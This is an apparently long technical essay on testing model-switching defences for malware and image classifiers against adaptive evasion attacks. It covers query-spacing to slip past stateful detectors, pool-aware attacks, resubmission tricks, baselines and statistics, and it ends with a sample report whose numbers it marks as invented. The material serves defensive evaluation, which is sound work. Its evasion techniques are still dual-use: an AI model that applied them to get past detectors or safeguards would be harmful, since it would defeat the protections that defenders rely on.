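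The MalProtect paper also leaves for future work an attacker who spaces out queries so that no two are in the stored history together. At one query in every 10,000, an attack of 100 queries on a service that receives 100,000 queries a day would take about ten days. The attacker would need to know roughly how long the history is. Spacing alone might not be enough, because some of MalProtect's scores compare each query with the training data instead of the history. In the paper's test with mixed traffic, attack queries made up at least 10% of the total, a thousand times the share in this example.

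Detectors for image classifiers have a longer record of attack and repair. *AdvQDet* (2024) tested OARS, an adaptive strategy that probes a detector to learn how different successive queries must be to avoid detection, then adjusts the attack. OARS succeeded 37% to 100% of the time against two earlier detectors, Blacklight and PIHA. AdvQDet reduced that success rate to zero and detected the attacks within about three queries on average. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded within 50,000 queries against the first stage of its detector, but doesn't rule out success with more. In both cases the detector's designers ran the tests, using an attack strategy that was already public when they built the detector.

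### Always assuming the highest threat

If the defender keeps StratDef at its default threat level, which assumes a strong attacker at α = 1, an attacker can't influence the choice of models by hiding among legitimate users or by flooding the service. The lone attacker in the earlier example would face the tree instead of the forest.

Misjudging the threat mainly causes false alarms. If the tree accounts for the 10% false positive rate at the top of the range for StratDef's best configuration on DREBIN, always using the tree would roughly double false alarms.

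For StratDef, this caution adds almost no computation, because only one model answers each query, whatever the threat level. Other precautions take more time. MalProtect can add 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to a query when it has to search its whole history, although a faster processor halved the delay. Trying every defence in SAGE's collection took 23 to 27 milliseconds per record, about ten times as long as using a single fixed defence.

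"Highest" also means only the highest level that the defender simulated, and StratDef's simulations did not include a pool-aware attacker.

A defender who doesn't trust any estimate of the intensity could mix the two models. If the forest answered 27% of queries and the tree 73%, accuracy would never be more than about 5 points below that of the better model, whatever the intensity. Always using the tree risks losing 6.9 points, and always using the forest risks losing 18.8. The defender therefore has a reason to mix models even when the attacker's examples are fixed. StratDef's experiments could not show this because the intensity was always known. The exact shares depend on the attacker's examples and would change if the attacker computed new ones on the forest and the tree together.

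## How should the test be run and reported?

A test of a model-switching defence has to measure how often an attacker with stated knowledge and resources succeeds, and how much of the defence's robustness comes from switching. Calling the attack "adaptive" doesn't guarantee that the test measures either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that designers tested almost no new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 recent defences, most of which their designers had tested this way, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one.

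Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how many defences fail in general. But their attacks used well-known tools and were simpler than the designers' own, which suggests that the fault lay in how the designers tested. They also conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A protocol can specify the order of the work and what to report, but a person still has to find each defence's weak point. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly concludes that defences tested only on fixed sets of attacks should not count as robust.

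### Fix the defence first

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified. If the designers then change the defence, they need to test it with a new attack. The paper compares the last of these attacks to the final evaluation of a model on test data.

The specification of a model-switching defence includes the trained models, the switching strategy for every threat level, the rule for estimating the threat level and any procedure for replacing models. Testers should also record how often each model answered. Ryan and colleagues object that it is unclear whether, or how often, DeepMTD replaced its models in Rashid and Such's comparison.

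If the defence builds new pools of models while it runs, the testers should freeze the procedure that builds them and give the attacker a copy. They can then finish developing the attack on practice pools and test it on pools that the procedure generates afterwards.

### Set out what the attacker wants, knows and can spend

The report should state whether the attacker needs to succeed once, on one particular submission, or every time, because retries help much more when a single success is enough. It should list the permitted changes to programs and say whether anyone rebuilt and ran the altered versions. It should also give separate figures for the attacker's budget of queries to the live defence and of computation on the attacker's own machines.

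Knowledge and effort should vary one at a time. A good recent model comes from Worae, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage*. Smart-home devices leave recognisable patterns in their encrypted traffic, and the defence disguises these by padding, splitting or delaying packets, choosing a method for each ten-second window. Here the attacker is the one with the classifier, which tries to identify the device. But the designers face the same problem as with model switching, since an attacker may learn how a changing defence behaves. They used five kinds of attacker, and each has a rough counterpart in a test of model switching:

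| Attacker | Experience of the defence | Counterpart for model switching |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | None | Attacks computed on undefended substitutes |
| A1 | Trained on one fixed disguise, which the defence then uses | Attacks on a single model that always answers |
| A2 | Trained on traffic from the same defence | Attacks computed on the pool and its switching strategy |
| A3 | As A2, then faces new random choices without retraining | The same altered inputs against new draws or a new pool |
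| A4 | Sees defended traffic in increasing amounts | A rising budget of queries or computation |

The comparison of A2 and A3 is especially useful because it tests whether fresh randomness gives further protection once the attackers have learned the overall pattern. Worae and colleagues measured the attackers' success by macro F1. On the three datasets, A2 scored 0.925, 0.791 and 0.832, and A3 scored 0.925, 0.793 and 0.832, so fresh randomness gave no further protection.

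A4 shows why testing at one budget is not enough. On one dataset, attackers' scores recovered from 0.821 to 0.898 after they saw about a third of the available defended traffic, then hardly improved. On another, scores rose only from 0.793 to 0.807 with all the available traffic. A test of model switching should likewise report evasion at several query budgets, such as 10, 100 and 500, while keeping the attacker's knowledge the same.

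### Keep the attacker's data separate

Worae and colleagues divided each dataset into four parts. They trained the first attackers on one, tuned the defence on another, let attackers study defended traffic on a third, and used the last only for the final test. They split the data by recording date or recording group because neighbouring windows from one recording are likely to be similar.

A malware test can use the same division. The defender trains models on the first part and selects models and probabilities on the second. The attacker develops the attacks on the third, and the fourth supplies the malicious programs for the final test. Testers should divide the programs before altering any of them, and keep all versions of a program in one part, preferably with the rest of its malware family. StratDef's original test lacked this separation.

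Testers should reserve at least one attack method for the attacker and keep it out of the defender's training, because using separate data does not make a method new to the defender. SAGE's selector lost much of its lead when its designers withheld some attack methods from its training.

### Attack each model, then the whole pool

Testers should start by attacking each model in the active pool separately, with the strongest attack they can build for it. These results show which single model is best and set a limit on what the defence can achieve. The pool-aware attacker then looks for one change that fools as much of the pool as possible, weighting each model by its probability of being selected. Neither step needs random draws, because testers know these probabilities and can calculate the exact chance that each altered input evades the defence.

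No single attack will be best for every input. *Obfuscated Gradients* therefore recommends scoring each input by the attack that works best on it. If $A$ is the set of attacks, $a(x)$ the altered version of input $x$ and $N$ the number of inputs, the evasion rate for one submission is

$$\hat\eta=\frac1N\sum_x\;\max_{a\in A}\;\sum_F p_F\,\mathbf 1[F\text{ misclassifies }a(x)].$$

For each input, the evaluator takes the maximum over attacks, then averages these maxima over all inputs. Averaging over inputs for each attack first, and then reporting the highest average, gives a figure that is never larger and often smaller.

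An example comes from Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. Their defence alters the confidence scores that an image classifier returns, so that an attacker who uses the scores to search for a change heads in the wrong direction. They ran two adaptive attacks on 1,000 images. One averages ten answers to remove randomness, and the other looks for patterns in the defence and reverses direction when it stops making progress. The table gives success rates in per cent:

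| Defence | Averaging attack | Reversing attack | Stronger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient confusion | 24.04 | 30.12 | 30.12 |
| Random scaling of scores | 36.19 | 23.55 | 36.19 |
| AAA, an earlier way of reshaping scores | 21.94 | 40.53 | 40.53 |

Each column ranks a different defence first. Javeri and colleagues treat the last column as their main result, which is much better than choosing one attack. But its figures are still too low for an attacker who can try both attacks on every image. Against gradient confusion, that attacker would succeed on between 30.12% and 54.16% of images, depending on how many images both attacks succeed on.

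The set of attacks should also include the standard version of the same attack. In the main experiments, with the same classifier, it succeeded against gradient confusion on 33.83% of images, more than either adaptive version. The limits on changes to the images may have differed, since they aren't given for the adaptive results. If they were the same, the adaptive versions were weaker than the attack they were meant to improve.

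Scoring each input by its best attack assumes that the attacker can tell which attack works. A pool-aware attacker can check by trying the attacks on copies of the models, but an attacker without copies has to submit each one, using up an attempt each time.

The attacks on single models also provide a check on the pool result. If $\hat\eta_F$ is the evasion rate against model $F$ alone, then

$$\max_F\,p_F\,\hat\eta_F\;\le\;\hat\eta\;\le\;\sum_F p_F\,\hat\eta_F .$$

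A result below this range means the pool attack missed changes the testers had already found, and a result above it means the attacks on the single models were too weak.

### Compare switching with not switching

Three baselines use the same models without the full defence:

- **The best single model.** If switching doesn't beat it, the defender could deploy that model alone. Testers should choose it on the defender's tuning data, because choosing it on the final test would give it the benefit of hindsight.
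- **The same pool, voting.** This separates the effect of movement from the effect of combining several models.
- **Uniform switching over the same models.** This shows whether the calculated probabilities improve on an equal draw.

Each baseline needs its own attack. Worae and colleagues trained a new attacker for every defence they compared, and this changed their conclusions. The table gives the macro F1 of these attackers, so lower scores mean better protection. The column without camouflage uses attackers trained only on ordinary traffic.

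| Dataset | No camouflage | Adaptive choice | Random choice | One method on a fixed schedule | Best fixed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IoT-2022 | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.928 | 0.923 |
| IoT Sentinel | 0.895 | 0.791 | 0.833 | 0.809 | 0.823 |
| UNSW | 0.854 | 0.834 | 0.796 | 0.799 | 0.792 |

Adaptive choice was the best defence against trained attackers only on IoT Sentinel. On CIC-IoT-2022, it was clearly the best against attackers who had never seen it, scoring 0.796 compared with 0.844 for the best fixed method (lower is better), but it lost that lead once the attackers had trained. On UNSW, choosing at random protected the devices better than choosing according to the traffic.

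The fixed schedule used about as much bandwidth on average as the adaptive defence, so comparing them could separate the effect of good choices from the effect of using more bandwidth. But on UNSW, the fixed schedule exceeded the bandwidth limit in 25.76% of test windows, compared with 0.088% for the adaptive defence. For model switching, the corresponding quantity to compare is computing time, because a vote runs every model and switching runs only one.

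### Check that the attack is strong enough

An attack can fail because the defence is robust or because the attack is poor. One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied made a neural network's response to its input jagged, so the gradient at any point was no guide to the response slightly further away. Its designers reported that a version with adversarial training had 50% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each point.

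The designers had tried an attack through an independently trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box test. Tramèr and colleagues reply that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can't normally disprove a claim of robustness below about 50%. This rule of thumb comes from image classifiers. Transfer attacks on Android malware detectors have done much better, but a failed transfer attack is still weak evidence of robustness.

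Several inexpensive checks can expose a poor attack:

| Check | Result to expect from a sound attack |
|---|---|
| Attack an undefended model | Accuracy falls close to zero |
| Remove the limit on changes | Every input evades the defence |
| Fill the pool with copies of one model | The evasion rate equals that model's own |
| Add steps and new starting points | The evasion rate rises, then levels off |
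| Search without gradients | Few successes that the gradient attack missed |
| Resubmit unaltered inputs | Errors only at the known clean error rate |

The second check would have flagged another of the 13 defences, which kept some accuracy under its designers' attacks even when the permitted changes were unreasonably large. The last check exposed a different fault in the same defence, which was random enough to misclassify an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could keep submitting the same image until the defence misclassified it.

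Testers also shouldn't assume that knowing more makes an attack stronger. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) studied attackers who use a chip's power consumption to infer what kind of image it is processing. The defence replaces pixel values according to a fixed rule. Retraining on altered images raised one attacker's accuracy from 45.5% to 56.5% at the defence's strongest setting, but lowered another's from 60.6% to 57.4% at the weakest.

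A real attacker would keep whichever version worked better, so the report should use the higher figure for each setting. Etim and colleagues retrained for only three passes through the data, and longer training might have helped.

### Allow for chance, false alarms and cost

Even when testers calculate the effect of the random draw exactly, the results still depend on chance in the training of the models, the attack's starting points and the choice of test programs. Testers should retrain the pool several times, repeat the attack on each version and report the spread of results. Submitting one altered program 100 times measures how reliably that program evades the defence, but the 100 submissions still count as one test program.

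Rashid and Such's comparison started from about 230 malicious programs on each dataset. With that many programs, an evasion rate of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 46%, if the programs are independent. If no program evades the defence, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.3%.

Programs from one malware family are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger than an interval that assumes independence would suggest. A cluster bootstrap accounts for this by repeatedly drawing whole families at random, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. The middle 95% of these results form the interval. When two defences face the same programs, the report should also give an interval for the difference between them, which is often narrower than the separate intervals suggest.

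Worae and colleagues applied this method to recording dates and groups. Their UNSW test had 5,676 windows but only four dates, so their significance test could not give a $p$-value below 0.125. They therefore relied on the size of the differences and whether these were consistent across dates.

Beside each evasion rate, the report should also give a false positive rate measured on benign inputs that the defender did not use for tuning. If a detector has an adjustable threshold, the fairest comparison sets every defence to the same false positive rate. A defence can also harm its owner more than the attackers. In the side-channel study, the strongest setting cut one protected image classifier's accuracy from 72.4% to 2.4%, while the attackers lost far less. The gradient-confusion defence left the predicted labels unchanged but added about 15% to the time per answer. For model switching, the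 report should include time per query, memory and the time needed to build a replacement pool.

Testers should account for attack intensity last, after measuring the evasion rate, the clean error rates and the false positive rate. They can then combine these rates for any expected mixture of traffic. If the defence changes its strategy with intensity, they have to measure the rates again for each strategy. The mixture helps a defender estimate daily errors, but it shouldn't be used to measure the attacker's strength.

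### Two recent studies by this standard

*HybridMTD* (Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, 2025) combines switching with voting. For each input, the defence draws four of ten neural networks at random and returns their majority label, breaking ties at random. The paper tests it on handwritten digits, tweets, network connections and heart signals, and also covers attackers who tamper with the training data.

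In four of the five evasion attacks, the attacker knows all ten networks, which is a good starting assumption. But the attacker computes each change to the input against only four of them, because four networks decide each answer. An attacker who doesn't know which four the defence will draw has good reason to target all ten.

Suppose a change makes four of ten networks give the same wrong label and leaves the other six correct. Switching to one network at random is then right 60% of the time, HybridMTD is right two-thirds of the time, and a vote of all ten is always right. If the change fools six networks instead, HybridMTD is right only a third of the time and the full vote is always wrong. Tahayori and colleagues compared their defence with a single network and with switching to one network at a time, but not with a vote of the whole pool.

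Four of the five evasion attacks on handwritten digits also fail the first check in the table, because they left a single undefended network with at least 78.92% accuracy. The fifth cut that network's accuracy to 0.26%, while HybridMTD kept 94.93%. Under one of the four weak attacks, a one-step attack, HybridMTD kept 98.69% and the undefended network 98.16%. Tahayori and colleagues, who designed HybridMTD, compare their one-step result with 23.8% for MTDeep and 71.43% for Morphence. In those two studies, the attack had reduced the undefended network to 0% and 9.98%, respectively. Tahayori and colleagues acknowledge that different settings make direct comparison difficult.

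Another result looks impossible as reported. On the network data, a transfer attack left one-at-a-time switching with 43.14% accuracy and HybridMTD with 99.84%. If $c$ of the four drawn networks are right, the vote is right with a probability of at most $c/2$: with one right answer out of four, the best outcome is a four-way tie. On average $c$ is four times the accuracy of a randomly drawn network, so

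$$\text{accuracy of the vote}\;\le\;2\times 43.14\%\;\approx\;86.3\%.$$

The two defences can't both have drawn evenly from the same pool and faced the same examples. The baseline may have used a single draw for the whole test. The two also have identical accuracy, F1 and recall on unaltered inputs in all four datasets, which is unlikely for two different procedures. Until someone checks the baseline, the gap is poor evidence that voting helps. The results also include only one figure per condition, without an uncertainty interval.

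Ryan and colleagues examined 122 papers of interest and found four systems that replace their models while running: Morphence, DeepMTD, MTDroid and Sardino, a successor to DeepMTD. They ran no attacks of their own, so their review can compare the designs but can't rank their robustness. They set aside static pools because an attacker may eventually profile every model, and they argue that replacing the models makes those profiles useless. However, they note that some attacks on Morphence still transferred well.

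Sardino produces new models in milliseconds, compared with about 45 minutes for DeepMTD, so it can use a new set for every camera frame. It doesn't check their accuracy, because checking 100 models would take 7.2 seconds. A tester would therefore have to sample many sets and report results for the worst ones as well as the average.

The review's eight recommendations cover matters such as training data, retraining and computing resources, but a designer would still need a plan for attacking the finished system. The review also points out that although MTDroid can replace its models after too many failures, a deployed detector has no record of which malware it has missed. A test that supplies the correct labels would therefore make MTDroid respond better than it could in real use.

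### Is full knowledge too much to assume?

Javeri and colleagues consider full access to a model often unrealistic when customers can only query it remotely. Tahayori and colleagues consider attackers who target more of the pool similarly unrealistic, although they had already given their attackers full knowledge of it. Full-knowledge tests also take more work, particularly for pools with decision trees.

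The objection is much weaker for connected devices because, as Ryan and colleagues note, an attacker can capture or buy one. Even for remote services, some developers prefer not to rely on secrecy. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), about Google's language models, argues that a real attacker who knows the defence will probably optimise against it, so its tests include attacks designed for each defence.

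Given this objection, the pool-aware result shouldn't be treated as a forecast, but it is still worth reporting alongside the limited-knowledge result. Comparing the two shows a defender how much protection depends on keeping the models secret. If the gap is large, storing the models securely and replacing them quickly matter a great deal.

Limited-knowledge attacks are also needed to check the strength of the pool-aware attack. If a query attack that doesn't use the candidate models beats the pool-aware attack under the same limits, the pool-aware search is too weak.

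### A completed report

The two tables below describe an imaginary malware detector, and **all their numbers are invented**. The first records the set-up and the checks.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Defence | Fixed before the attack; random forest 50%, decision tree 30%, neural network 20% of queries |
| Attacker's goal | Evasion on one submission; also at least once in ten |
| Permitted changes | Adding features only; testers rebuilt and ran every program |
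| Knowledge | Three levels, up to all models and probabilities, but never the draw |
| Effort | Up to 500 live queries; 1,000 search steps and 20 starting points per program |
| Test data | 1,000 malicious programs from 200 families; 10,000 benign programs; none used by the defender |
| Evasion of each model alone | Forest 50%, tree 60%, network 65% |
| Permitted range for the pool result | 25% to 56% |
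| Check with unlimited changes | 100% evasion |
| Check with three copies of the forest | 50% evasion, the same as the forest alone |
| Repeats | Five retrained pools; intervals from resampling families |

The second table compares the defence with its baselines, using a new attack for each. Evasion rates are shares of the 1,000 malicious programs. In this example, fewer programs evade the switching defence than the best single model when the attacker has one submission, but more do when the attacker can resubmit. Fewer programs evade voting in both cases, and it raises fewer false alarms, but it takes almost three times as long per query.

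| Result (all numbers invented) | Best single model | Uniform switching | Switching defence | Same pool, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, attacker has training data only | 21% | 19% | 18% | 11% |
| Evasion, 500 queries without the models | 36% | 33% | 32% | 24% |
| Evasion, pool-aware, one submission | 50.0% | 48.3% | 47.5% | 40.0% |
| Difference from the switching defence, in points (95% interval) | +2.5 (0.3 to 4.7) | +0.8 (−0.6 to 2.2) | – | −7.5 (−9.7 to −5.3) |
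| Evasion, pool-aware, at least once in ten submissions | 50.0% | 74.4% | 73.6% | 40.0% |
| False positive rate | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Time per query | 4.0 ms | 2.7 ms | 2.9 ms | 8.0 ms |
| Expected evasions per day, with 100 adversarial queries in 100,000 | 50 | 48 | 48 | 40 |
| Expected false alarms per day, with 95,900 benign queries | 1,900 | 3,100 | 2,800 | 1,400 |
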